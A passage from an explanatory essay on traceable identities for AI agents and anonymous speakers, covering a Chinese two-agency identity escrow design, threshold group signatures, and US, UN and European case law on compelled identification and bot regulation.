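The baker can't do any of this alone, because no business has the operator's name. He et al. defend this restriction because it keeps identities away from companies that would exploit them. The baker therefore needs an official who is willing to start a trace, which is a problem if the operator has friends in the local government.

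SIC could also see that the other 499 agents share the same reference number. That would reveal the campaign without naming anyone, which the forum can't do by comparing the agents' addresses. But SIC could just as easily combine everything it knows about the nurse's agents into one profile, and a single disclosure by the ministry would attach the nurse's name to it. Giving each agent a separate reference number would prevent this, but would make it harder to trace or cut off several agents at once. He and colleagues leave that choice open.

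Each agent also uses the same public address on every site, so sites that compare records can follow it from one to another. Its tasks may then reveal its owner, even if it never gives a name. For example, booking medical appointments for one household could identify that household.

The trace may identify the wrong person. The ministry checks each person only once, and that person can then link any number of agents. The operator could pay one resident to enrol and run all 500 agents under that resident's identity. Even a trace that worked perfectly would then lead to the resident. He and colleagues expect a market in such stand-ins, since other real-name systems have produced one, and admit that finding the real culprit may take ordinary detective work.

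The system could also let a government stop a dissident's agents without learning who the dissident is. SIC can cancel the credentials of all the agents linked to one reference number, and sites that check credentials will then reject those agents. SIC's rules require a formal request from an authorised government agency, but He and colleagues say it isn't settled which agencies qualify or whether the person affected can appeal.

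### Launch and similar schemes

The paper appeared in July 2026, when the system was in internal testing and a public launch was planned for the third quarter. No report of a launch is readily available, though an official service could open without much publicity. News about other Chinese identity schemes for agents is easy to mistake for news about this one.

On June 26, China's standards agency released seven guidance documents on connecting agents, partly to address weak traceability, according to SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026). Yicai (2026) reported that more than 2,000 agents had received identity codes under these standards by late July.

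The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, runs another scheme. Its centre in Xiamen began trial operation on September 18, the second to do so after Beijing's (Xinhua, 2026). By October 9, the institute had opened the network to applications from companies, universities and developers (Securities Times, 2026).

The institute isn't among the operators that He and colleagues name. The news reports describe agents with traceable identities but don't mention dividing knowledge between agencies. They are good evidence that China wants agents to be traceable, but not that it uses the more private design.

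The people who wrote the paper also have a stake in the system. Yifan He founded and runs Red Date Technology, a Hong Kong company that helped develop the platform and owns part of the joint venture that operates it. SIC owns most of that venture. The other three authors work for SIC, CNNIC and the state agency that verifies organisations for the system.

Some of these ties date back at least to RealDID, an earlier identity scheme for people. Red Date took part in the scheme, which the Ministry of Public Security led together with a blockchain network run by SIC, according to Biometric Update's *China's project to verify real-name digital ID leans into national blockchain ambitions*. When RealDID launched, Yifan He argued that authenticating users has to be a government function and compared it to showing an official ID before boarding a plane, according to South China Morning Post's *Blockchain-managed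 IDs arrive in China with new government-backed scheme*.

He and his colleagues disclose their interests and tell readers to weigh the paper accordingly. Outsiders can't inspect or reproduce the system, so they have to take the word of people who built or run it that the claimed protections work. The weaknesses these people admit are more credible than the protections they claim, because they had reason to leave the weaknesses out.

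They have promised to publish how often authorities use the tracing power, if the government permits it. They warn that a count of zero could mean that the system deters misuse, that it is too new, or that hardly anyone has adopted it.

### The limit the authors concede

The separation between the agencies is institutional, and the cryptography does not stop a state that can compel both of them from identifying anyone in the system. He and colleagues say that Chinese authorities can lawfully do so. Each agency is supposed to require a valid legal order, but no technical control would block an improper order.

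The split still protects people from anyone with access to only one agency's records. Unlike the Twitter employees accused of passing user data to Saudi Arabia, a corrupt employee at SIC would find only a reference number. A thief who copied the ministry's database wouldn't learn who ran which agent.

He and colleagues also argue that two separate demands make abuse more visible, since each agency can log its own step. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because both logs belong to the state and no oversight body can currently combine them to reconstruct a trace. A body that could do so would also be able to connect agents to people, so better auditing would weaken the split between the agencies.

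No one tells people that the authority has learned their identity, either. Someone traced through the Chinese system would therefore have no opportunity to go to court, as the users behind MontCo Community Watch did because Meta warned them.

### Group signatures and split keys

*Group signatures*, which David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced in 1991, build identity escrow into the signature itself. Any member of a group can sign a message, and readers can confirm only that a member signed it. A designated *opener* can find out which member.

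If the national nursing register set up such a group, a typical design would work like this:

1. The register gives each nurse a different secret signing key and a member number.
2. The nurse's phone signs the post. It also encrypts the nurse's member number with the opener's public key and attaches the result.
3. The phone adds a zero-knowledge proof that the signer belongs to the group and that the encrypted number is their own. Otherwise the nurse could attach a colleague's number.
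4. The forum checks the signature with one public key that covers the whole group. It can't tell which nurse signed, or whether two posts came from the same nurse.
5. If a court orders it, the opener decrypts the number attached to that post, and the register supplies the name.

The opener doesn't take part when the nurse posts, so it has no running list of who writes where. But a single dishonest opener could secretly decrypt the number on every post it found. The usual solution is to split the opener's key among several holders, so that at least a set minimum of them, the *threshold*, must cooperate to decrypt a post's number.

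Suppose judges in five countries each hold a share, and any three can open a signature. With toy numbers, let the key be 8. Whoever sets up the system hides it in a formula with two random coefficients, here 4 and 1:

share = 8 + 4x + x², keeping the remainder after division by 17

Each holder gets the result for a different x:

| Holder (x) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 13 | 3 | 12 | 6 | 2 |

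Three points determine a curve of this kind. Holders 1, 2 and 3 can recover the key by calculating 3 × 13 − 3 × 3 + 12 = 42, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 17. Any other three holders can do the same with different multipliers. Holders 1 and 2 alone learn nothing about the key, because the missing share could be any number from 0 to 16 and each would produce a different key.

In a real system, each holder uses its share to partially decrypt one member number, and combining three partial results reveals that number and no others. The holders shouldn't put the key itself back together, because anyone who saw it could open every signature.

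A threshold can make proper traces more reliable and improper ones rarer at the same time. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each holder independently grants 90% of proper requests and 10% of improper ones:

| Arrangement | Proper requests that succeed | Improper requests that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 90% | 10% |
| Two holders, both needed | 81% | 1% |
| Any three of five | 99.1% | 0.9% |

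These figures depend on the holders being independent. If one government controls three of the five, it can open any signature, as a government that controls both agencies can in the Chinese design. If the holders are judges in five different countries, a government would have to persuade at least two foreign judges.

He and colleagues accept that a threshold design resists abuse better than theirs. They cite a 2006 proposal by Köpsell, Wendolsky and Federrath that combined threshold group signatures with disclosure only to law enforcement. They say they did not use a threshold because the ministry's service already returned anonymous reference numbers, while a threshold would have required rebuilding the national identity system. They add that lost keys would be difficult to replace at that scale, and that too few key holders might be available for an urgent case.

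Their strongest objection is that, in practice, governments would appoint the holders. Spreading the holders across countries addresses this, but the holders would then need to agree on what counts as wrongdoing. Insulting a head of state is a crime in some countries and protected speech in others. A government may also refuse to let foreign judges veto a trace that its own courts have approved, and the governments that dissidents fear most are probably the least likely to accept this.

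### Remedies and exceptional access

Supporters of escrow argue that a legal remedy requires a way to reach a specific person. They compare escrow with three other ways to hold agents accountable. Monitoring can show exactly what an agent did without identifying anyone to sue. A bad reputation may warn future customers but doesn't compensate those already harmed. Preventive controls sometimes fail. In their view, a system in which nobody could ever trace an agent would provide immunity.

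This is convincing for damages, but less so for stopping an agent, removing a post or blocking an account, because none of these requires a name. Escrow can even make blocking harder. Under the Chinese design, sites can't tell that a banned agent and its replacement belong to the same person, so they depend on SIC to cut that person off.

He and colleagues also argue that some lawful tracing is unavoidable, because no major jurisdiction permits fully untraceable financial or contractual activity at scale. That supports escrow for an agent that moves money, but it doesn't show that an agent posting an opinion needs the same treatment. One of their examples is the legacy of the EU's Data Retention Directive, which required telecom companies to keep records of everyone's communications. The EU's Court of Justice struck it down in 2014 for interfering too much with privacy.

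The opposing case comes from a longer dispute over *exceptional access*, meaning a built-in way for governments to get at information that security measures otherwise protect. Hal Abelson and other computer scientists set out their objections in 1997, and again in 2015 in *Keys Under Doormats*. They were writing about encrypted data, but He and colleagues accept that the criticism extends to identity escrow and reply to three parts of it:

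| Objection | Reply | Strength of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| The access mechanism gives attackers one valuable target | The two agencies hold halves that are useless separately | Good against a thief or insider at one agency, but an attacker could break into both |
| It adds complexity, which creates security flaws | The split relies on separate institutions and needs no new cryptography | Partial, as they admit. The connector, credentials and site checks can still have flaws |
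| It sets a precedent that other governments will follow | None from the architecture | They concede that the design doesn't answer this |

Intruders have exploited lawful access systems before. In 2004 and 2005, unknown attackers used the wiretapping functions built into Vodafone Greece's network to listen to calls on more than 100 phones, including the prime minister's. Vodafone had not bought the software needed to manage those functions. That case involved a single company, so a system split between two agencies should be harder to exploit in the same way.

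Splitting the power to trace offers no protection against a government that widens the lawful uses of tracing. An authority that starts with serious crime might later trace people over civil disputes or minor infractions, and each trace would still follow the rules. He and colleagues recommend an independent oversight body, expiry dates for tracing powers and published statistics, but describe these as reforms still needed. If each trace required the consent of a minimum number of foreign judges, they could refuse the wider uses, which makes this the better answer to this part of the criticism.

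### Private power or state power

He and colleagues propose choosing between designs according to who poses the greater threat to the user. They favour escrow when that is companies and other private parties, because it keeps the user's name from all of them, and credentials that users control when it is the state. The choice can change, because escrow is easier to justify for acts with serious legal consequences and is unacceptable where courts don't credibly restrain the tracing authority.

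The nurse seems a good candidate for escrow, since the main threat comes from the hospital's managers. The forum, the agent company and anyone who hacked them would have no name to give the managers. The hospital would have to persuade a legal authority that the post was unlawful, which should be difficult if the allegations are true and the authority looks at the evidence before ordering a trace.

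If the tracing authority orders a trace before considering the evidence, the hospital could use a weak defamation complaint to discover the nurse's identity. The nurse would get no warning and couldn't object in time. If the state runs the hospital, the test's distinction between private and state power no longer holds, because the managers and the tracing authority may answer to the same officials.

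The test gives a much clearer result for a dissident under an unaccountable government. It rules out escrow, because the state is the greater threat and the courts don't restrain it. If the dissident enrolled anyway, the police could learn their identity even though advertisers couldn't.

He and colleagues decline to say whether China passes their test, saying that this requires legal analysis beyond their expertise. There is strong evidence that it fails for political speech. In 2017 Zhou Qiang, then president of China's Supreme People's Court, publicly told judges to resist the idea of judicial independence.

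The test identifies the right risks, but it is hard to use as a rule for a whole country, partly because a government that fails it is unlikely to apply it honestly. Most users may have more to fear from companies than from the police, so a government could justify escrow on their behalf even though escrow would endanger a minority of dissidents. The test's result can also change after an election or a coup, and the new government would inherit the records.

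He and colleagues argue that a country with independent courts should refuse tracing requests from a country without them, unless the request meets the standards of the country receiving it. This would give some protection from the old government to exiles who linked an agent in their new country. It would not protect exiles who still used an agent linked at home, because the old government could get both halves without asking anyone abroad.

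## When a state may make speakers verify themselves

Whether a court would refuse a trace, or strike down the law behind it, depends on the legal test it applies. Courts developed most of these tests in disputes over leaflets, membership lists, pornography and newspaper comments, so applying them to a law that makes people prove they are human takes some guesswork.

### Names on leaflets

In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the US Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People to hand over its members' names. Members had lost jobs and faced threats of violence after their names became public. Two years later, in *Talley v. California*, the Court struck down a Los Angeles ban on unsigned handbills. The city said the ban helped it find people responsible for fraud and libel, but the ban covered every handbill, including the one in the case,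 which urged a boycott of shops accused of discriminating in hiring.

The leading case began with a $100 fine. In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax in Ohio, some of them signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio required campaign literature to carry the name and address of the person responsible. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), applied "exacting scrutiny", under which a law that burdens political speech must be narrowly tailored to serve an overriding state interest. Ohio offered two interests:

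- **Informing voters.** The Court held that an author may leave out their name like any other part of a text, and that a stranger's name tells readers little anyway.
- **Preventing fraud and libel.** The Court accepted this aim, but Ohio already punished false campaign statements directly. The name rule also covered truthful leaflets by people acting alone, months before a vote, and a dishonest author could simply have given a false name.

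A law that made everyone on a town forum post under a legal name would probably fail for the same reasons. But the Court left room for a narrower identification rule, and it has upheld several laws that require disclosure:

| Case | What the law required people to disclose | Why the Court allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| *United States v. Harriss* (1954) | Limited information about lobbyists | Lobbyists have direct access to legislators, and secrecy can look like corruption |
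| *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) | Campaign contributions and spending | Voters can see whom a candidate may favour, and donors find it harder to buy favours |
| *Doe v. Reed* (2010) | The names of people who signed a referendum petition | Disclosure helps protect the integrity of elections |
| *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) | Who was behind certain campaign advertisements | Voters can make better-informed choices |

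*Buckley* also allowed an exemption for minor parties that show a reasonable probability of threats, harassment or reprisals against their donors. *McIntyre* distinguished spending reports from signed leaflets because a report reveals much less about what a person thinks.

Under these cases, a state might reach the operator of the 500 fake residents by requiring anyone who spends more than a certain amount on a coordinated campaign to report the spending, while leaving individual posters alone. Such a law would resemble the rule in *Buckley* more than Ohio's. However, *Buckley* concerned elections for public office, where money can corrupt a candidate, and that reason for disclosure is weaker in an argument about a town's planning policy.

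Courts apply other tests when someone wants to unmask a particular speaker. Lamo and Calo (2019), in *Regulating Bot Speech*, describe the most common approach in defamation cases, which comes from a New Jersey case called *Dendrite*. If the hospital sued over the nurse's post, it would have to:

1. notify the nurse and allow time to object;
2. identify the exact statements it considers defamatory;
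3. produce enough evidence to support every element of its claim;
4. persuade the court that its need for the name outweighs the harm of unmasking the nurse.

This would protect the nurse fairly well if the allegations were true, because the hospital would struggle to produce evidence that they were false. A grand jury can obtain a speaker's identity much more easily. In 1972 the Supreme Court held that journalists could not refuse to name their sources to a grand jury, and in 2017 a federal appeals court applied the same reasoning to people who had reviewed their employer anonymously on the website Glassdoor. That helps explain why the users who criticised ICE have had more trouble with grand jury subpoenas than with administrative ones.

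### Age checks and a weaker test

The Court was more lenient about age checks in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025). Texas requires commercial websites to verify that visitors are adults if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. Visitors can show government identification or use transaction records, such as those from a mortgage. A site that knowingly breaks the law risks a penalty of up to $10,000 a day.

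The case turned on which of three levels of scrutiny applied:

| Level | Typical law | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | Targets protected speech because of its content | The law is the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling interest |
| Intermediate | Burdens protected speech only incidentally | The law advances an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and doesn't burden substantially more speech than necessary |
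| Rational basis | Restricts only unprotected speech | Any conceivable set of facts gives the law a rational basis |

By six votes to three, the Court chose intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law. Its reasoning ran as follows:

1. A state may keep minors away from material that is obscene for them.
2. That power includes the ordinary means of enforcing it, such as the proof of age that shops demand.
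3. Adults have a right to see the material, but no right to see it without proving their age.
4. The law therefore burdens adults only incidentally.

Justice Elena Kagan replied in dissent that adults have a full right to this material and that the law singles it out by content, which normally calls for strict scrutiny. The Court had applied strict scrutiny to a very similar federal law in 2004. The Cato Institute's *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* also criticises the idea that courts can apply a weaker test to a burden on speech than to a ban.

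The level of scrutiny affects how much privacy a state must preserve. Under strict scrutiny, Texas might have had to accept a zero-knowledge proof that shows only that a visitor is over 18, if it worked as well as a passport. Under intermediate scrutiny, Texas can insist on the passport. The plaintiffs argued that face scans would carry less privacy risk, but the Court said Texas didn't have to choose the least restrictive method.

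The majority also thought that websites and verification companies had "every incentive" to protect users' privacy. Kagan warned that they might sell the records, lose them to hackers or receive a subpoena for them. Discord's loss of identity documents, disclosed less than four months later, supports Kagan's view of the risk, though not necessarily her view of the law.

*Paxton* offers limited support for identity checks on political speech. In a footnote, the Court agreed with Justice Kagan that burdens and bans on fully protected speech face the same scrutiny. It applied a weaker test in this case because the First Amendment protects the sexual material at issue for adults but not for children. Political speech, such as a comment about a hospital or a school tax, is fully protected regardless of the reader's age.

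### The United Nations and the European Court

Outside the United States, the most widely applicable test comes from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty most countries have ratified. The treaty doesn't mention anonymity, but its drafters rejected a proposal to add the words "anonymity is not permitted", partly because an author might need the protection of anonymity.

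Kaye (2015), writing as the UN's expert on freedom of expression, applied the treaty to anonymity and encryption. In his view, a state that restricts either must meet three conditions:

- A precise, public law must authorise the restriction, and a court or other independent body must supervise it.
- The restriction must protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, or public health or morals.
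- It must be necessary and proportionate, which means choosing the least intrusive measure that could work.

Kaye concludes that blanket bans on anonymity fail this test and that states should not make people identify themselves to get online. He criticises real-name registration, including a Russian rule for bloggers with at least 3,000 daily readers, which was an early version of the checks that get stricter as a speaker's audience grows. He also opposes making people register to buy a SIM card. Court orders against particular people can be lawful.

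Identity escrow would probably fail this standard if a state made everyone join. Kaye rejects key escrow, in which users deposit their encryption keys with the government or a third party, because it depends on the keeper's honesty and creates a database worth attacking. Splitting the records between agencies, as the Chinese design does, partly answers the objection about the database. But Kaye also says people can't seek a remedy unless someone tells them about a disclosure, and the Chinese system doesn't notify the people it traces. His recommendations are not binding, and China has signed the treaty but not ratified it.

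The European Court of Human Rights can issue binding judgments against the 46 member states of the Council of Europe. It has not treated anonymity as absolute. In *K.U. v. Finland* (2008), someone had posted a sexual advertisement in the name of a 12-year-old boy, and Finnish law gave the police no way to make the internet provider identify the culprit. The Court held that Finland had failed to protect the boy's privacy.

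A national court must weigh the interests on both sides before it orders anyone to identify an anonymous speaker. In *Standard Verlagsgesellschaft v. Austria (no. 3)* (2021), politicians wanted a newspaper to identify readers who had insulted them in its comment section, and Austrian courts ordered it to do so. The European Court of Human Rights ruled that the commenters were not journalistic sources, who have stronger protection. It still found that the order violated freedom of expression, because the Austrian courts had not balanced the politicians' interests against the value of anonymous political debate. In *Benedik v. Slovenia* (2018), it found a violation of privacy after police obtained the name behind an IP address without a court order.

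The European Court has been more willing to let states collect identities in advance. In *Breyer v. Germany* (2020), it upheld a law that makes phone companies record who buys prepaid SIM cards, the kind of registration that Kaye opposes. The court found that the law required only limited data and contained enough safeguards. A government that wanted people to register before posting would probably cite the judgment, but it doesn't settle whether a state could require this, because the court examined the complaint as a matter of privacy, not freedom of expression.

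States can also encourage identity checks without ordering them. In *Delfi v. Estonia*, the European Court allowed Estonia to hold a news site liable for anonymous defamatory comments. Kaye warned that such liability would lead sites to demand real names, or to close their comment sections if they couldn't afford moderators.

### If machine output is not speech

All these cases assume that a person is speaking. An American lawsuit, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, raised the question of whether a chatbot's words count as speech. A mother sued after her 14-year-old son, who had talked with an AI character for months, died. The judge was "not prepared to hold" at that early stage that the output was speech, and let claims of negligence and product liability proceed. The parties settled in January 2026.

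A rule that machine output has no constitutional protection appears to affect only machines. Branum argues that it would also burden people, in five steps:

1. If the Constitution protects human expression but not machine output, protection depends on whether a person wrote, selected, edited or knowingly adopted the words.
2. Governments and platforms would want to separate the two. A court can do this in one lawsuit, with access to prompts and logs, but a platform has millions of posts and often only the words themselves.
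3. Classifiers, file histories and personhood credentials can't show whether someone stands behind a particular text.
4. Institutions would therefore ask a question they can answer, which is whether a real person holds the account.
5. If people challenged the check, the state could cite *Paxton* and say that it was regulating unprotected machine output and burdening people only incidentally.

A court might apply intermediate scrutiny even to a law that required everyone to prove they are human before posting on large platforms.

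The limits of the tools are well established, but much of the rest of the argument depends on predictions about institutions. Branum expects platforms to start sorting human posts from machine-made ones partly because of changes to Section 230, the law that shields American websites from liability for what their users post. No court has decided whether the law covers chatbot output, and some members of Congress want to repeal it. A site that became liable for machine-made posts would have a reason to look for them. Or it might decide that sorting was hopeless and remove harmful posts regardless of who wrote them.

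Courts might also refuse to extend *Paxton* this far. The majority relied on a long tradition of checking ages in shops, while American tradition disfavors making political speakers identify themselves. A personhood check would also do little to stop machine text, since a verified person can paste in a chatbot's essay. Even under intermediate scrutiny, a state would therefore have trouble justifying the burden on every human user. A government could plausibly make the argument Branum identifies, but would be far from certain to win.

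### The case for excluding machine output

Branum summarises several reasons scholars give for denying that model output is speech. Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy argue that no person is speaking, because nobody knows a model's words before it produces them. Peter Salib holds that the output isn't the protected speech of the model, its developer or its user. David Atkinson, Jena Hwang and Jacob Morrison argue that models have no intent to communicate.

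The practical case for their view is that treating output as speech could obstruct ordinary safety law by giving chatbot makers a defence that manufacturers of dangerous toys don't have. If a state restricted what a companion chatbot may tell a child in distress, the rule would target the content of the chatbot's words, so it might face strict scrutiny, which laws rarely survive.

Supporters of this view can also answer much of Branum's concern. When a company's chatbot talks to a customer, nobody needs to work out whether a human wrote the words. People who write or adopt a text would keep their rights, so a court could strike down a verification mandate under *McIntyre* without giving machine output any protection.

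Branum accepts that rules for known chatbot providers avoid the problem, but the reply is less convincing when the source of a post is in dispute. If a state required labels only on machine-written election posts, the outcome of a case over a missing label could depend on whether the accused had to prove that they had written or adopted the post, or the state had to prove that they hadn't.

She would instead ask whose rights a particular law burdens. A chatbot has none, but its users may have a right to receive information, and the judge in *Garcia* allowed the company to rely on that right. Her approach would let courts uphold many safety rules without first classifying every sentence as human or machine. It would also give companies a constitutional argument in more cases, which the other scholars want to avoid.

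### Narrower rules

Several existing kinds of law address harm from bots without making every speaker prove they are human:

| Rule | Whom it binds | Must speakers prove they are human? | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety duties for chatbot providers | The company that offers the chatbot | No | AI text that users post elsewhere |
| California's bot disclosure law | People who use undisclosed bots to deceive others in sales or elections | Possibly, if someone accuses them | Bots used for other purposes |
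| Fraud and impersonation law | Anyone whose deception meets the legal definition | Usually not, because the deception is illegal whoever wrote it | Misleading campaigns that fall short of the definition |

California's law took effect in July 2019. It forbids using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote, unless the bot discloses what it is. An early draft covered bots used for any purpose, which would have included jokes and art projects. *I Smell a Bot*, a law review comment, suggests expanding the commercial part of the law so that it no longer needs to mention politics, which would make a free-speech challenge less likely to succeed.

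Even this law might not cover the operator of the 500 fake residents. If the operator were trying to sway a planning decision, they would not be selling anything to the forum's users or influencing an election. A broader law would cover them, but the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model* warns that imprecise bot-labelling laws can silence the people they are supposed to protect.

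Lamo and Calo give the example of an account that keeps posting eccentric criticism of a local politician, who reports the account as an undisclosed bot. To investigate, a prosecutor has to find the person behind the account. If that person wrote every post, they have broken no law, but they may have to give up their anonymity to prove it. A politician could therefore use a bot law to unmask a critic without showing that the criticism was false.

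In 2019 Lamo and Calo suggested that people might prove they were human by holding a conversation. That no longer works, now that people mistake machines for humans in Turing tests. A personhood credential helps less than it seems to, because a bot's operator is also a person and could hold one.

Lamo and Calo recommend writing a solution into the law, such as letting a third party vouch for an account or penalising people who make false accusations to silence someone. Courts could also borrow from *Dendrite* and require evidence of automation before ordering a site to reveal a name. Public activity data can supply such evidence without identifying anyone, as when it pointed to software in the Matplotlib case. A bot that posted only a few times a week would leave much weaker evidence, so this safeguard would let some bot operators stay anonymous.

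### When voluntary checks stop being voluntary

Branum argues that verification can become coercive even if the state doesn't require it, because unverified speech starts to look suspicious once verified speech gets more trust or visibility.

Simple arithmetic shows how this could happen. Suppose a forum has 900 human accounts and 100 bots, and the bots can't pass verification:

| Share of people who verify | Unverified people | Unverified bots | Bots' share of unverified accounts |
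|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| 50% | 450 | 100 | 18% |
| 80% | 180 | 100 | 36% |
| 95% | 45 | 100 | 69% |

Each time another person verifies, readers have more reason to distrust unverified accounts, because bots make up a larger share of them even though the number of bots stays the same. This gives the remaining people a stronger incentive to verify, until only those with the most to lose from verifying have not done so. The effect would be weaker if bots could rent credentials, since verified accounts would then deserve less trust.

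Platforms can add to the pressure to verify by ranking verified accounts higher. Recommendation code that Twitter published in March 2023 multiplied the scores of posts from subscribers with blue "verified" badges by four for readers who followed them, and by two for other readers. However, subscribers mainly had to pay and confirm a phone number, and they could keep a pseudonym. The code doesn't show how many people subscribed to avoid losing readers, or how many stopped posting.

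Reddit puts less pressure on most users, because it asks for proof only when an account shows signs of automation. China's scheme for agents is voluntary, but it applies more pressure because sites can refuse agents that haven't joined. The claim that voluntary checks become compulsory is therefore most convincing where sites exclude unverified users. It is also plausible where sites only rank those users lower, but there is little direct evidence of how people respond to that.

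American constitutional law gives users little protection from this kind of pressure, because the First Amendment restricts the government and not private companies. If a forum chose on its own initiative to hide unverified posts, the nurse couldn't rely on *McIntyre*. The forum could instead rank accounts by their past conduct, which would reward a pseudonym with a good record. But that would push the nurse to post from an established account, whose history contains clues to the nurse's identity.
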